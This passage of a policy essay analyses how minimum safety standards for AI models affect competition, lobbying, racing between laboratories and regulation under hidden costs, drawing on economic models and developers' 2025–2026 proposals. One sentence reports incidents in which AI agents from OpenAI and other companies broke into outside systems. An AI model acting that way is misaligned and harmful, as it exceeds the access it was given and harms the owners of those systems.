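That second loss occurs only if buyers will pay extra for a safer product. A business that uses a model as an agent may well pay for resistance to hijacking, so a developer whose models resist it well could lose its advantage if a mark forced every rival to catch up. Few customers will pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers build weapons, so a leader has no premium to lose there and might even gain if its rivals had to take on a cost it already bears voluntarily. The quality models are therefore a better guide to marks for reliability and data security than to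 marks for catastrophic misuse.

Whether a standard benefits society also depends on how firms compete. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000), firms choose how much to sell rather than what price to charge, and a mild standard always reduces total welfare. If a shortage of computing power limits how many customers each AI developer can serve, Valletti's assumption may be more realistic than Ronnen's.

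### Committing early to get a weaker mark

A leader that expects to lose from a standard can try to influence it before the regulator sets it. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, found that a minimum standard raises total welfare and the quality of both firms' products but reduces industry profits. In the published version, *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (2000), the high-quality firm commits to a quality level before the regulator acts, so the regulator chooses a weaker standard and welfare falls.

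The quality models suggest one reason for this. A stricter standard is beneficial partly because it leads the leader to improve its product to stay ahead. If the leader has already set its quality, that benefit disappears and the regulator has less reason to be strict. The three economists conclude that corporate self-regulation may do less good than it seems, and that long delays between passing a law and writing the detailed rules are dangerous.

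AI developers published their safety frameworks before California, New York and Illinois required them, and the three states then based their laws on those frameworks instead of setting a pass mark. The model predicts this sequence. But legislatures short of technical staff might have done the same even if the companies had not acted strategically. A company can also rewrite a framework far more easily than a manufacturer can rebuild a factory, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pledge to pause. A regulator shouldn't accept a weaker standard because of a commitment that a company can withdraw.

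A leading developer may also hesitate to show the regulator how cheap safety can be. Puller (2006) studied companies whose innovations affect the next environmental or safety rule. An innovation may lead the regulator to tighten the rule for everyone, including the innovator, which he calls the ratchet effect. The tighter rule may also raise costs for rivals that lack the innovation. Whether the company wants the tighter rule depends on which effect is larger.

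Both effects appear in the three-developer example. If the low-cost developer persuades the regulator to raise the mark from 1.41 to 1.5, its profit rises from 0.75 to 1.22 because the high-cost developer leaves. If the regulator then raises the mark to 2, nobody else leaves and the low-cost developer loses 0.22. That developer would therefore publicise a cheap new safeguard before the first increase but keep quiet about it before the second.

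### Other reasons to want strictness or laxity

A developer may also want a strict mark because it expects the mark to make customers trust AI more. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes this argument in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), where he describes strong safeguards as part of the infrastructure for widespread adoption. A developer can gain in this way even if no competitor leaves the market. In the example, a mark of 1.41 would benefit the low-cost developer if trust raised its revenue by more than 25 per cent. The increase would have to exceed 50 per cent for the middle developer and 100 per cent for the high-cost developer. Trust gives every developer some reason to accept a mark, but the reason is strongest for the developer with the lowest safety costs.

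Another motive is to ease competitive pressure. A common rule can let a company spend time on safety without falling behind, as the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) notes in its account of a formal model of the race to build AI.

A known mark may also be better for developers than the alternatives. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) warned that about 1,000 bills then before state legislatures could produce a patchwork of rules. One national rule can be cheaper to follow than many different ones, even if it is stricter than most of them. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter article, described a harsher possibility: the federal government would refuse every request to release a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public until the government had a safety standard it trusted. A developer would then welcome almost any mark it could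 pass, because passing would allow it to release its model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so any such refusal was not permanent, but the fear of one could still have influenced what developers asked for.

Developers have simpler reasons to want a lax mark. Safety work costs money and delays release, and a developer that cannot meet the mark may lose its whole market. Open-weight developers have more to fear than most, because they cannot add or improve filters once users are running the model themselves. Start-ups may fear the cost of the test as much as the mark, and an investor in many small developers would have the same interest. A large developer may also prefer a lax mark if it believes that foreign rivals will ignore the rule or that its own next model would fail.

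Companies can also seek lighter rules by choosing where to operate. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe how firms move activities to countries with light rules and share the gains with those countries, for example through well-paid jobs and exports. Ireland attracted technology companies this way and then had a reason to keep its rules light, while some of the downsides fell on other European countries. Digital services suit this strategy because a company can supply them from a distance. Lancieri and colleagues think firms use it fairly rarely, though, partly because governments can extend their laws to activities abroad.

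### What developers have asked for

OpenAI's public position changed considerably between August 2025 and September 2026. Its 2025 letter emphasised harmonisation and the danger of slowing innovation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed that the most capable models undergo a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would decide what to do and publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release its model without penalty.

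This is a mandatory evaluation without a pass mark. It could still influence developers, since few would want to publish a bad result and then explain why they had ignored it. OpenAI also asked for annual independent audits and a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks. Such a law would protect the company from harsher state rules as well as conflicting ones.

Another part of the June proposal could raise rivals' costs. Federal agencies would ban frontier models from government systems unless they had gone through a recognised safety evaluation, and the evaluators would have to examine each system as users receive it, including its safeguards. A company that serves its own closed model can submit one system, but an open-weight model may run in many set-ups with different safeguards, and it isn't clear who would pay to evaluate each one. The rule may be sensible for government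 computers, but it would probably give closed developers an advantage in selling to the government.

On 9 September 2026, Lehane called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. He wanted governments to agree on safety bars that would determine when development should slow or stop, and wrote that safety should come first if developers could not meet the bars without slowing down. These bars are closer to a pass mark than anything in the June proposal, though he did not say how high they should be or who could enforce them. He asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December.

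OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, protecting young people and screening synthetic DNA orders. According to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, the company had previously lobbied against some of them. The statement encourages states to keep legislating until Congress acts, and does not repeat the request to override state laws. But it refers approvingly to the June blueprint, so OpenAI has not clearly given up that request.

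The company says it changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities, but it was also under other pressures. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the call followed several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and other companies had broken into outside systems, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company about to go public has a strong interest in reassuring investors that neither an accident nor an unexpected law will ruin it.

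Anthropic supported tighter regulation earlier. Its draft federal bill goes further than OpenAI's June proposal in one important respect, by letting a judge halt a dangerous model at the government's request. Anthropic appears to have low safety costs, so its support fits the prediction for a low-cost developer. Yet the draft would exempt companies whose AI revenue and research budgets are both below its thresholds. If Anthropic mainly wanted to drive out smaller rivals, it would have little reason to exempt so many of them.

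OpenAI also wants the rules to exempt start-ups and small developers and apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. This conflicts with its request for rules based on capability, because a small company can have a powerful model, as Z.ai does. Lawmakers would have to choose between the two principles. Rules based on capability may reach the inexpensive competitors that a large developer would like to burden, whereas under rules based on resources, large developers would mostly burden each other. Lehane adds that the rules should not become a policy against open-weight models, most of which he says compete on cost, control and speed instead of trying to reach the frontier.

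*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a later OpenAI proposal, goes further. It asks governments to impose security duties on companies that host models, companies that build services on them, and users, as well as on frontier developers. These duties concern cybersecurity and are not a pass mark for models, but hosts of open-weight models would have to meet them, and some of these hosts are much smaller than OpenAI.

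Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some protections only if other developers did too. That condition gives the company a reason to prefer a common requirement over acting alone, but it is equally consistent with wanting no requirement, because the company could then skip those protections.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the idea to AI. He cites the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies have more reason to lobby than the public does, because each large company gains a great deal from a favourable rule while each member of the public loses little. Regulators also need technical knowledge that the companies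 have. Dickinson expects laws aimed at particular technologies to protect established firms and discourage experiments. He would rely mainly on older, general rules about harm, contracts and fraud.

According to NDTV, critics close to the White House argue that the AI developers behind recent proposals want rules that would protect their own dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs.

The charge has some support. In the worked example, a mark just above 2.45 drives out both rivals and gives the low-cost developer the whole commercial gain. Someone reading a law that set this mark might not be able to tell that this was its purpose. OpenAI also wants Congress to start from state laws that let developers write their own safety frameworks.

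Lehane replies that frontier laboratories already write most of their own rules, so public standards and independent checks would reduce their power. The proposed exemptions support him, since a company gains little from costly rules that exempt its rivals. But an exempt company that grows will eventually have to comply with rules that the large developers will have helped to write.

Lobbying can also produce weak rules or none. Lancieri and colleagues describe companies encouraging governments to regulate lightly, and governments using regulation to protect local firms from imports. NDTV reports that technology laws struggle to pass in Congress partly because the companies lobby heavily and make political donations. Anyone who suspects a strict rule because a large developer supports it therefore has as much reason to suspect a lax one.

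Dickinson's alternative of relying on general law may be enough for defamation or fraud, but developers would be judgment-proof after a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, because none could pay the damages.

### Why support does not reveal a motive

A developer that fears a catastrophe and one that wants to burden its rivals may ask for the same law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company in OpenAI's position would call for national rules nine times out of ten if it cared only about safety, and eight times out of ten if it cared only about profit. By the likelihood ratio used earlier for test results, the call should raise the odds that the motive is safety by a factor of only 9/8. Real companies also have mixed motives, and their safety staff, lobbyists and investors may support the same proposal for different reasons.

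The details of a proposal are more informative, because companies with different motives would ask for different things. A company that wanted to exclude small rivals would oppose exemptions for them, but OpenAI and Anthropic both propose exemptions. A company that wanted strictness for its own sake would accept a regulator with power to stop its models. Anthropic's draft allows this through a judge, while OpenAI's June blueprint ruled it out. OpenAI's request to override state laws could be an attempt to avoid harsher rules, but a company that only wanted consistent rules might ask for the same thing.

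Even if a regulator knew why a developer wanted the rule, that would not be enough to decide whether to adopt it. In the example with switching customers, suppose that those who switch keep the full benefit of using a model, and that harm depends on how many people use each model. Society's total is then 1.29 at a mark of 1.41, when all three developers remain, and 6.68 at a mark of 3, when only the low-cost developer remains. That developer also earns almost twice what it would without a mark, so the public would benefit even if the developer asked for the strict mark purely out of self-interest.

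The calculation leaves out the harm a monopolist might do by raising prices and slowing progress. The best mark that keeps two developers in the market is 2.45, which gives society 3.90. If the monopolist's conduct destroyed more than about 36 per cent of the benefit of AI models, society would do better with this lower mark and two developers. A regulator choosing between the marks needs an estimate of that loss, and it should not rely on the developer asking for the higher mark to supply one.

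## How does a mark change competition to build and release models?

A developer that skimps on safety can release its model sooner, and in a race, being first may matter more to it than the risk of an accident. A mark that every developer must meet removes this temptation, because none can release sooner by doing less safety work than the mark requires. But developers can still race to build more powerful models, and a mark that only some of the firms behind a product must meet can make the product less safe.

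### Why rivals cut safety without a mark

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early formal model of competition between AI developers. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) describes that model as a game in which each developer makes a single decision and may sacrifice safety to finish first.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first developer to build a new system wins a prize of 10 and the others get nothing. A hasty developer always finishes before a careful one, and developers that make the same choice have equal chances of winning. But a hasty winner's system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize and costs every developer 5.

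Two careful developers each have an expected payoff of 5. If one becomes hasty, it is sure to finish first, and its expected payoff rises to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 5.5. The careful one's falls to −1.5, so it would do better to be hasty too. Both end up hasty, each with an expected payoff of 2 instead of 5.

| Developers in the race | Each expects if all are careful | Each expects if all are hasty |
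|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.00 | −0.10 |

With five developers, each expects to lose by racing. None can avoid that loss by being careful alone, because a careful developer would give up its chance at the prize and still suffer if another caused a disaster.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, derive a similar result for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The firms in their model divide resources between speed and safety. If there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The risk rises with the number of firms, because a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed, whereas in the example it stays at 30 per cent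 however many developers there are.

Firms in such a race may welcome a common rule. If a mark required all five developers in the example to be careful, each would expect a payoff of 2 instead of −0.1. All developers can gain from a mark when haste endangers all of them, whereas only the one with the lowest safety costs can gain when they simply compete for a fixed amount of revenue, as in the earlier example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find only that commitment devices (which hold firms to choices they would otherwise abandon), mergers, limits on resources and cautious public entry into the race can improve welfare in some environments. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. A limit on computing power that reduced risk in one industry could therefore increase it in another with more or fewer firms.

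Developers also don't know exactly how close their rivals are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) studies how this uncertainty affects investment in safety when developers differ in capability. In the two-developer example, suppose one developer might be so far ahead that it would win even if it were careful. If it knows this, it will be careful and expect a payoff of 10. If it knows that a hasty rival has drawn level, it will be hasty. If it is unsure, it will be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 44 per cent chance that it has the large lead. Publishing test results could therefore make a leader more careful if it had underestimated its lead, or hastier if it had overestimated it. With a binding mark, both developers would have to be careful whatever they believed.

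### When a weak mark backfires

The firms in these models compete for the same prize. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) instead study two interdependent firms at different points in a supply chain. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

The regulator first announces a floor, or minimum level of safety, for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split their future revenue. Next, the developer decides how safe to make the general model, and finally the specialist decides how much safety to add. Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product. If either firm walks away, neither earns anything.

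Let b₀ be the safety of the general model and b₁ the safety of the finished product. In the paper's simplest case, with revenue split equally, the developer earns b₁/2 − b₀² and the specialist earns b₁/2 − (b₁ − b₀)². Each firm pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the extra revenue, so without a floor each stops after adding 0.25. The finished product's safety is then 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

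Suppose the product already exceeds 0.49, and the regulator sets that level as a floor for the specialist alone. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if the general model has no safeguards, so the developer adds none. The specialist does all the safety work and barely makes a profit, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the floor.

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Safety of product | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
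|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue by stopping its safety work than it would save. A floor just above 0.375 reduces safety the most, by about a quarter. A floor above 0.5 makes the product safer.

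Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist double the product's safety and raise each firm's earnings by a third. The firms could not have achieved this by promising it to each other, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by adding only 0.25 once the developer had done its share. If the firms contribute equally, both do better than without a rule as long as the floor for the finished product is between 0.5 and 1.5.

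The split of profits also depends on who must meet the floor. A floor of 1 on the specialist alone produces an equally safe product, but the general-purpose developer keeps all the profit. A company that builds general-purpose models therefore has a commercial reason to argue that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

The table's figures come from one choice of costs and revenue, but Laufer and colleagues prove both effects more generally. They show that some floor on the specialist alone lowers safety, however the firms share revenue, provided each receives some. They also show that slightly raising what both firms must contribute leaves both better off. The proofs assume that cost rises with the square of the safety added and that safety is the product's only attribute. When performance matters too, the evidence comes from numerical examples. In one,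 a floor on three specialists made the product less safe in two of their three markets.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring in a different model of the supply chain, where several specialists compete for customers and each negotiates a fee with the developer. A weak floor on the specialists changes nothing, and a stricter one never reduces investment in safety, though a very strict one may lead them to stop using the developer's model. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' use of a simple cost function and to their not modelling competition and bargaining explicitly. The order of moves probably matters too. Tsoy's developer invests before it negotiates, so skimping on safety leaves it with a less valuable model to sell, whereas Laufer's developer has already agreed its share by the time it invests.

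These results are also theorems, and they rest on different assumptions. Tsoy treats the specialists as identical and leaves out catastrophic risks. A weak rule can therefore backfire when upstream firms have secured their revenue in advance, but a regulator should not expect every weak rule to do so.

A pass mark can't backfire in this way among rival laboratories, because none of them can leave the work of making its model safe to a competitor. The problem could arise with open-weight models if a law required the companies that host a model to add safeguards but required nothing of its developer. Rivals can still benefit from commitment, since each may be willing to do more if it knows the others must. But Laufer's firms gain because customers pay more for a safer product, whereas rival laboratories may gain mainly by avoiding a shared disaster, as in the race for a prize.

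### When one rival is ahead

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a regulator.

Each of the two firms in the model chooses how fast to develop at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety level, representing the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate that neither firm controls. While the more capable AI model is above this level, a disaster may occur at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

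Whether the firms race depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit growth they gain from speed. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a unit of a firm's own capability adds 2 to the growth of its profit, and a unit of its rival's subtracts 1. If both race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1. If both slow to the pace of safety, it grows at 0.5. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to growth, so permanent restraint cannot last if the risk of disaster per unit of time is below 0.5. Endless racing cannot last if the risk is above 1, because a firm that slowed to the pace of safety while its rival raced on would give up growth of 1, which is less than the risk it would avoid.

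When the risk is between 0.5 and 1, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint. In one of the paper's examples, where the risk is equivalent to a constant 0.9, two firms that start level with each other and with safety can each expect 16 per cent more profit from restraint than from racing. But if a leader slows down and its rival never does, the leader expects about 1.5 per cent less profit than if it had raced. Each firm may therefore keep racing because it expects the other to, although both would prefer that they both slow down.

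Where both outcomes are possible, a common mark might only need to assure each firm that the other will slow down. Where the risk is low, the mark would have to restrain two firms that both prefer to race. Low risk here means low compared with the firms' profits. The firms in the model lose only future profit in a disaster, so a race that makes sense to them could still be far too dangerous for everyone else.

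When one firm is ahead and both follow the strategy of restraint, the follower races until it catches up. The leader either stops at once or races to a chosen distance above the safety level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. It gives up its lead because it expects both firms to stay at the safety level afterwards. If safety is too far behind, waiting is not worthwhile and the leader races on indefinitely. A limit on residual risk would have a similar effect on unequal developers, since it would stop the leader first and let the follower continue.

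Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they are building. Developers often use a model internally before they release it, so a rival may not learn of an advance for some time. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model becomes visible, and begins to earn money and create risk, only after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts.

This matters only at intermediate risk. At low risk, restraint fails even if firms can see everything, and at high risk it can hold however long the delay. With the figures above and a constant risk of 0.9, restraint fails if a firm can build a secret lead that raises its profit more than about 84 per cent above what it would earn under restraint. An evaluation that applies only at release would leave developers free to build such a lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies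 could help by revealing progress before release.

A developer that can see its rival speeding up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from trying. Greater openness could therefore ease this race, even though it might intensify a race in which each developer makes only one decision. The conditions for racing and restraint are proved, but the parameter values in the examples are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real values, so a regulator can't use the model to determine which case today's developers are in.

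### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Developers also compete over when to release a model they have already built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two equal firms that can release at once or spend a period testing first. A safe model earns money and an unsafe one causes harm, for which the firm is partly liable. If a release proves unsafe, the firm can withdraw it. A firm that releases a safe model before its rival keeps more than half of the market when the rival enters.

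Suppose two firms each have a model with a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the correlation between the two models' risks is 0.5. A safe model earns 1 per period when its firm has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm 4.5. There are two periods, which carry equal weight. An immediate release then has an expected first-period profit of 0.8 − 0.9, or −0.1. A test would reveal any danger with certainty, so the firms would jointly do best to wait.

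If both firms wait, each expects a payoff of 0.44. If both release at once, each expects 0.39, and there is a 28 per cent chance that at least one releases an unsafe model. Whether each firm waits or releases depends on how much of the market a first mover keeps.

| Share kept by first mover | Profit from releasing alone | Profit from waiting alone | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.376 | 0.404 | Both wait |
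| 60% | 0.412 | 0.368 | Both wait or both rush |
| 70% | 0.484 | 0.296 | Both rush |

When the first mover keeps 70 per cent, a firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. At 60 per cent, a firm prefers to wait if its rival waits, but to release early if its rival does. Choi and colleagues call this second case a race driven by fear of missing out. A mark that required both firms to pass the test before release would prevent both kinds of race and raise each firm's expected profit from 0.39 to 0.44.

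Similar technology makes a premature release more likely. If developers use the same methods, one firm's model is more likely to be safe when its competitors' models are safe. A firm that releases a safe model will therefore face a competitor later more often, which makes a head start worth more.

Firms can also wait longer than is best for their joint profits. Suppose the two models are either both safe or both unsafe, and testing catches only three-quarters of unsafe models. The other firm then learns from the first release whether its own model is safe. If the chance of danger is 25 per cent and the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market, a firm that goes first expects a profit of 0.075, while a rival that waits expects 0.30. If both wait and rely on their own tests, each expects 0.13. Neither wants to go first, although a release by one would raise their total expected profit from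 0.26 to 0.375.

That loss of profit isn't reason enough for a regulator to hurry the firms, because the public would bear much of the harm if the experiment went wrong. Choi and colleagues conclude that when the harm to society is large, it is usually best for neither firm to release in the first period. The exception is when the future counts for much more than the present, because early learning is then more valuable. A more accurate test would give the firms information without exposing the public to the experiment. Waiting is also more valuable if a developer can't withdraw its model, as with open weights, since a bad result would come too late to limit the damage.

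These results are theorems for two equal firms and two periods, but the figures in the examples are invented. Real developers differ in how quickly they could pass a test. Under a binding mark, the first developer to pass would gain the first-mover advantage, so a developer with low safety costs might reach the market sooner than a rival with an equally capable model. Competition could then reward developers for doing safety work faster.

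### One laboratory's restraint and a common rule

A company that slows down voluntarily may achieve little if each developer fears falling behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how little a voluntary slowdown achieves when three laboratories compete. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ends the prospects of all three.

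The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes two starting assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe during it is 75 per cent. A common rule that maximised the three laboratories' joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

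If only one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, it cuts capability research from 50 per cent of its computing power to 0.06 per cent. Its rivals respond by cutting theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the first laboratory's own work becoming less dangerous, since the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if its rivals had not responded.

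If one laboratory held back, its rivals would not necessarily slow down. Gan shows that a little restraint by one laboratory can make the others speed up if the prize is small compared with what every laboratory keeps when there is no catastrophe. In the baseline case, the prize is exactly the size at which rivals do not respond to a very small change.

Gan explains the race by asking how much safer another month of delay must make the industry before a laboratory will accept it. Risk here means cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. The required reduction is r under the common rule and

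N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

for a racing laboratory. Here r is the monthly discount rate, N the number of laboratories, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and π the prize's share of the total value at stake. With r at 0.25 per cent and three laboratories, the first term is 0.75 per cent, because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its speed creates. Competition for the prize adds 7.5 percentage points. A racing laboratory therefore accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times as much as the common rule would require.

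Gan proves the formula, and also proves that laboratories race faster than the common rule would allow, provided that an extra month of delay is worth more when they are moving faster. The numbers depend on values that Gan chose or fitted. He set κ so that the laboratories would spend 50 per cent of their computing power on research, so the 7.5 points follow from the racing speed he assumed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ produces a race at the assumed speed. The figure of 27 per cent is best read as an illustration that one company's restraint can fall far short of a common rule.

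Gan's common rule limits research rather than setting a pass mark, so his results for safety effort are a better guide to what a pass mark might do. If audits led every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. But the laboratories would also speed up, raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. If a common limit on research were added to the same safety effort, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 per cent. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race.

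Laboratories also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. When it produces 25 per cent more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if their speed stayed the same. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement. The model overstates how much laboratories could speed up, since it leaves out income from customers during the race. Devoting 25 per cent of their computing power to safety and 75 per cent to research would leave none for serving customers.

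Publishing research could also slow the laboratories. Gan proves that if they all published their capability findings immediately, they would choose the same pace as under the common rule. None could get ahead of the others, and each would account for all the hazard its research added. But a laboratory that delayed publication or kept some findings private would regain an advantage. Publication would also help foreign competitors and could help people who want to misuse the technology, though the model does not include misuse.

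Laboratories in Gan's model never have to pass a test before they continue, so the model doesn't rule out that a pass mark could limit speed. An evaluation at release would leave a developer free to train its next AI model while the current one waited for approval. If the developer had to pass before using a model internally or training a stronger one, slow safety work would also delay capability research, and the mark would act more like Gan's common rule.

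## Can the mark be fitted to each developer when its costs are hidden?

A regulator can only partly fit the mark to each developer when costs are hidden. If it simply asks developers what safety costs them, they will all say it is expensive, and the result will be worse than one mark for everyone. The regulator can do better by offering several options and letting developers choose, provided it can charge or pay them, or restrict a release in a way that removes much more of the harm than of the value.

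### If the regulator simply asks

In the three-developer example, separate marks of 2.83, 2 and 1 gave society 2.13, compared with 1.70 under the best uniform mark. To set separate marks, the regulator has to know each developer's safety capability, k. Suppose it lets each developer declare its own k and sets each mark accordingly.

| Developer | Profit if it declares its true k | Profit if it claims k = 1 |
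|---|---|---|
| Low-cost (k = 4) | 0 | 0.88 |
| Middle (k = 2) | 0 | 0.75 |
| High-cost (k = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A low-cost developer that reported its costs honestly would spend everything it earned on safety, so it claims to have high costs. The middle developer does the same, and all three then face a mark of 1. Total welfare is 0.93, just over half of the total under the uniform mark.

The regulator could audit developers' claims about their costs. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) derives an optimal policy for a regulated firm, in which the regulator audits when the firm reports high costs and orders a refund if its actual costs turn out lower than the report implied. In the AI example, the low-cost developer gains 0.88 by lying. If an audit exposed half of all false claims, the penalty would have to exceed 1.75 to deter the lie, which is more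 than the release is worth. Safety costs are also hard to audit because the same engineers and computers often make a model both safer and more capable, so a company can choose how much of the shared cost to report as safety spending.

### What honesty costs

Instead of checking claims, the regulator can try to make honesty the developer's best choice. The revelation principle simplifies the search for rules that do this. If any set of rules produces the outcome the regulator wants, so does a set under which each developer just reports its private information truthfully. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) states this principle and applies mechanism design to licences that depend on noisy test results.

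Suppose that after long negotiations a developer with k = 4 would end up with a mark of 2.4. The regulator could skip the negotiations and announce that any developer declaring k = 4 will get 2.4. If a developer with k = 4 could gain by declaring k = 2, it could also have gained by negotiating as if its k were 2, so it would not have ended up with 2.4.

The regulator therefore needs to consider only schemes in which each developer does at least as well with the option meant for it as with any other (incentive compatibility), and at least as well as it would by staying out.

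*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) solves a problem of this kind. The regulator sets a monopolist's price and subsidy according to the costs the firm reports, so that the firm never gains by misreporting and never makes a loss. In the AI example, the regulator would pair each mark with a payment.

| Option meant for | Pass mark | Payment | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
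| High-cost developer | 1 | pays 0.50 | 0 |
| Middle developer | 2 | receives 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Low-cost developer | 3 | receives 0.88 | 0.75 |

The middle developer could pretend to be the high-cost one. Meeting a mark of 1 would cost it only 0.25, so it would keep 0.25 after paying the fee of 0.50. Its own option therefore has to leave it at least 0.25. The low-cost developer could likewise take the middle developer's option, which would leave it 0.75. These profits are information rents, the gains developers keep because the regulator can't see their costs. The high-cost developer gets none because there is no developer with higher costs for it to imitate.

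Total welfare is 2.18, slightly more than separate marks achieved when the regulator knew every cost but paid nothing, because the subsidy lets the low-cost developer afford a safety level of 3. But taxpayers must pay 0.63, and the largest payment goes to the low-cost developer. Few governments would want to defend the subsidy if that developer were OpenAI or Anthropic.

A regulator can reduce rents by asking less of weaker developers. In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator maximises a weighted sum of the consumers' gains and the firm's profit. If it gave profit half the weight of consumers' gains, it would keep the low-cost developer's mark at 3, lower the middle developer's from 2 to 1.6, and withdraw the high-cost developer's option. Total rents would fall from 1 to 0.32, and total welfare (counting profit in full) from 2.18 to 2.04. Lowering the middle mark reduces rents because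 the low-cost developer's rent is the amount it would save by meeting that mark more cheaply than the middle developer could, and the saving is smaller on an easier mark.

*Regulating a Monopoly with Quality Choice under Asymmetric Information* extends Baron and Myerson's model to a firm that also chooses its product's quality, and finds that both quality and quantity are lower when the regulator can't see costs. Hidden costs are therefore likely to reduce safety somewhat, even if the regulator designs its payments perfectly.

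### Rewarding safety with a wider release

A regulator without money for subsidies can still use permission to release more widely as an incentive. Suppose it allows a limited release, for instance to a capped number of customers, that brings 0.6 of the revenue, benefit and harm of a full release. The limited release requires a mark of 1, and a full release requires a higher mark.

The high-cost developer takes the limited release, earning 0.6 and spending 0.5 on safety. The middle developer would make a profit of 0.35 from the same option, so it will choose a full release only if that is at least as profitable. Its profit would then be 1 − s²/4, so the highest mark the regulator can demand is 1.61. At that mark the low-cost developer also prefers a full release.

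| Developer | Society's gain under a uniform mark of 2 | Society's gain under the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| High-cost | 0 (excluded) | −0.14 |
| Total | 1.70 | 1.31 |

The menu does worse than the uniform mark. Admitting the high-cost developer makes society worse off, because its safety work costs 0.50 and the limited release brings a net benefit of only 0.36. The regulator also can't set as strict a mark for the other two developers, because they could switch to the limited release. If excluded developers would release outside the regime, the best uniform mark gives 1.29, and the menu is better by only 0.02.

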